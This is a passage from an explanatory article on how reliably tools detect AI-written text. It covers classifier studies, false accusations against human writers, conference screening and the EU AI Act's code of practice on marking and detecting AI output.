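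Newer models were not steadily harder to detect. To find out when detection fails, Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own classifiers and set each to a false positive rate of 1%. Classifiers trained only on a vendor's earlier models caught more than 85% of rewrites from 18 of 20 new versions, but only 26.6% from GPT-5 and 3.8% from Muse-Glimmer. Those two versions differed most in vocabulary from their closest predecessors. A single classifier trained on all 23 versions flagged 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Using 23 separate classifiers, and flagging a text if any one of them did, caught nearly all the rewrites but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. Commercial vendors face a similar trade-off between missing AI text and flagging human text, and their customers can't see how they balanced the two.

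This test used Pangram 3.3.2, the version Epoch AI had used in June, before Muse-Glimmer came out. Pangram retired that version on 30 September 2026, before the study appeared.

Tests disagree most on texts that mix human and AI writing. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) describes a trial on 81 essays which suggested that Turnitin may overstate light AI use and understate heavy use. *Trusting AI to detect AI* (2026) found that hybrid editing let up to 88% of AI-generated content escape detection. But in a study of 160 academic papers published in June, Pangram correctly identified AI use in 37 of 40 papers that combined human and AI text, and in 37 of 40 AI-written papers that a person had rewritten.

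### Editors and accused writers

NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), which reports the June study, also describes how editors and clients use detectors. The ghostwriter Sally McGraw sent a writing sample to a prospective client, who replied that several detectors had flagged it. McGraw says she wrote it all herself and believes she lost the job because of the result. The client told NPR that she had screened the sample but chose another writer for experience and fit. McGraw now avoids em dashes and leaves out some commas, hoping her writing will look human.

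Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, temporarily closed submissions in 2023 after their number doubled. He doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors, but thinks some could help overwhelmed editors if they check the results. "Submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation," he said. The Authors Guild compared the atmosphere around detectors to witch hunts and warned that an author can lose a contract because of a false positive.

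According to Nakajima and Mizuno, the AI conference NeurIPS analysed every submission to its 2026 position paper track with Pangram and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review based on the results. If Pangram's false positive rate on such papers were the same as on the PNAS abstracts, it would wrongly flag at most about one wholly human paper among the roughly 970 submissions. It would probably also fail to flag many papers that newer models had rewritten.

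### Official requirements

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out how they can comply. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July. The duty doesn't apply to firms that supply only marking or detection tools, but they may sign the code too.

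The code mainly concerns watermarks and signed metadata. It uses the term "forensic detection" for detection that needs no prior marking, the kind Pangram and GPTZero sell, and makes it optional. According to the code, such methods were not "mature enough" to meet the Act's quality requirements when it was published. Signatories who offer them may restrict the results to verified expert users.

Signatories must measure the error rates of the marking and detection tools they provide on texts of varied length and content, as far as possible using data that played no part in development. They must repeat the measurements after the texts are altered, for example by paraphrasing, inserting look-alike letters, or translating into another language and back. The code sets no maximum error rate, prescribes no shared test texts and doesn't require anyone to alter human writing as well. Its glossary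 describes an error rate as the probability of wrongly classifying content as AI-generated. Read literally, this leaves out AI texts that a tool fails to detect.

The code also doesn't give schools a way to compare products. Until recognised benchmarks emerge, signatories test their tools on internal benchmarks and report the results according to industry best practice. NIST's contests don't solve this problem, because vendors don't have to take part.
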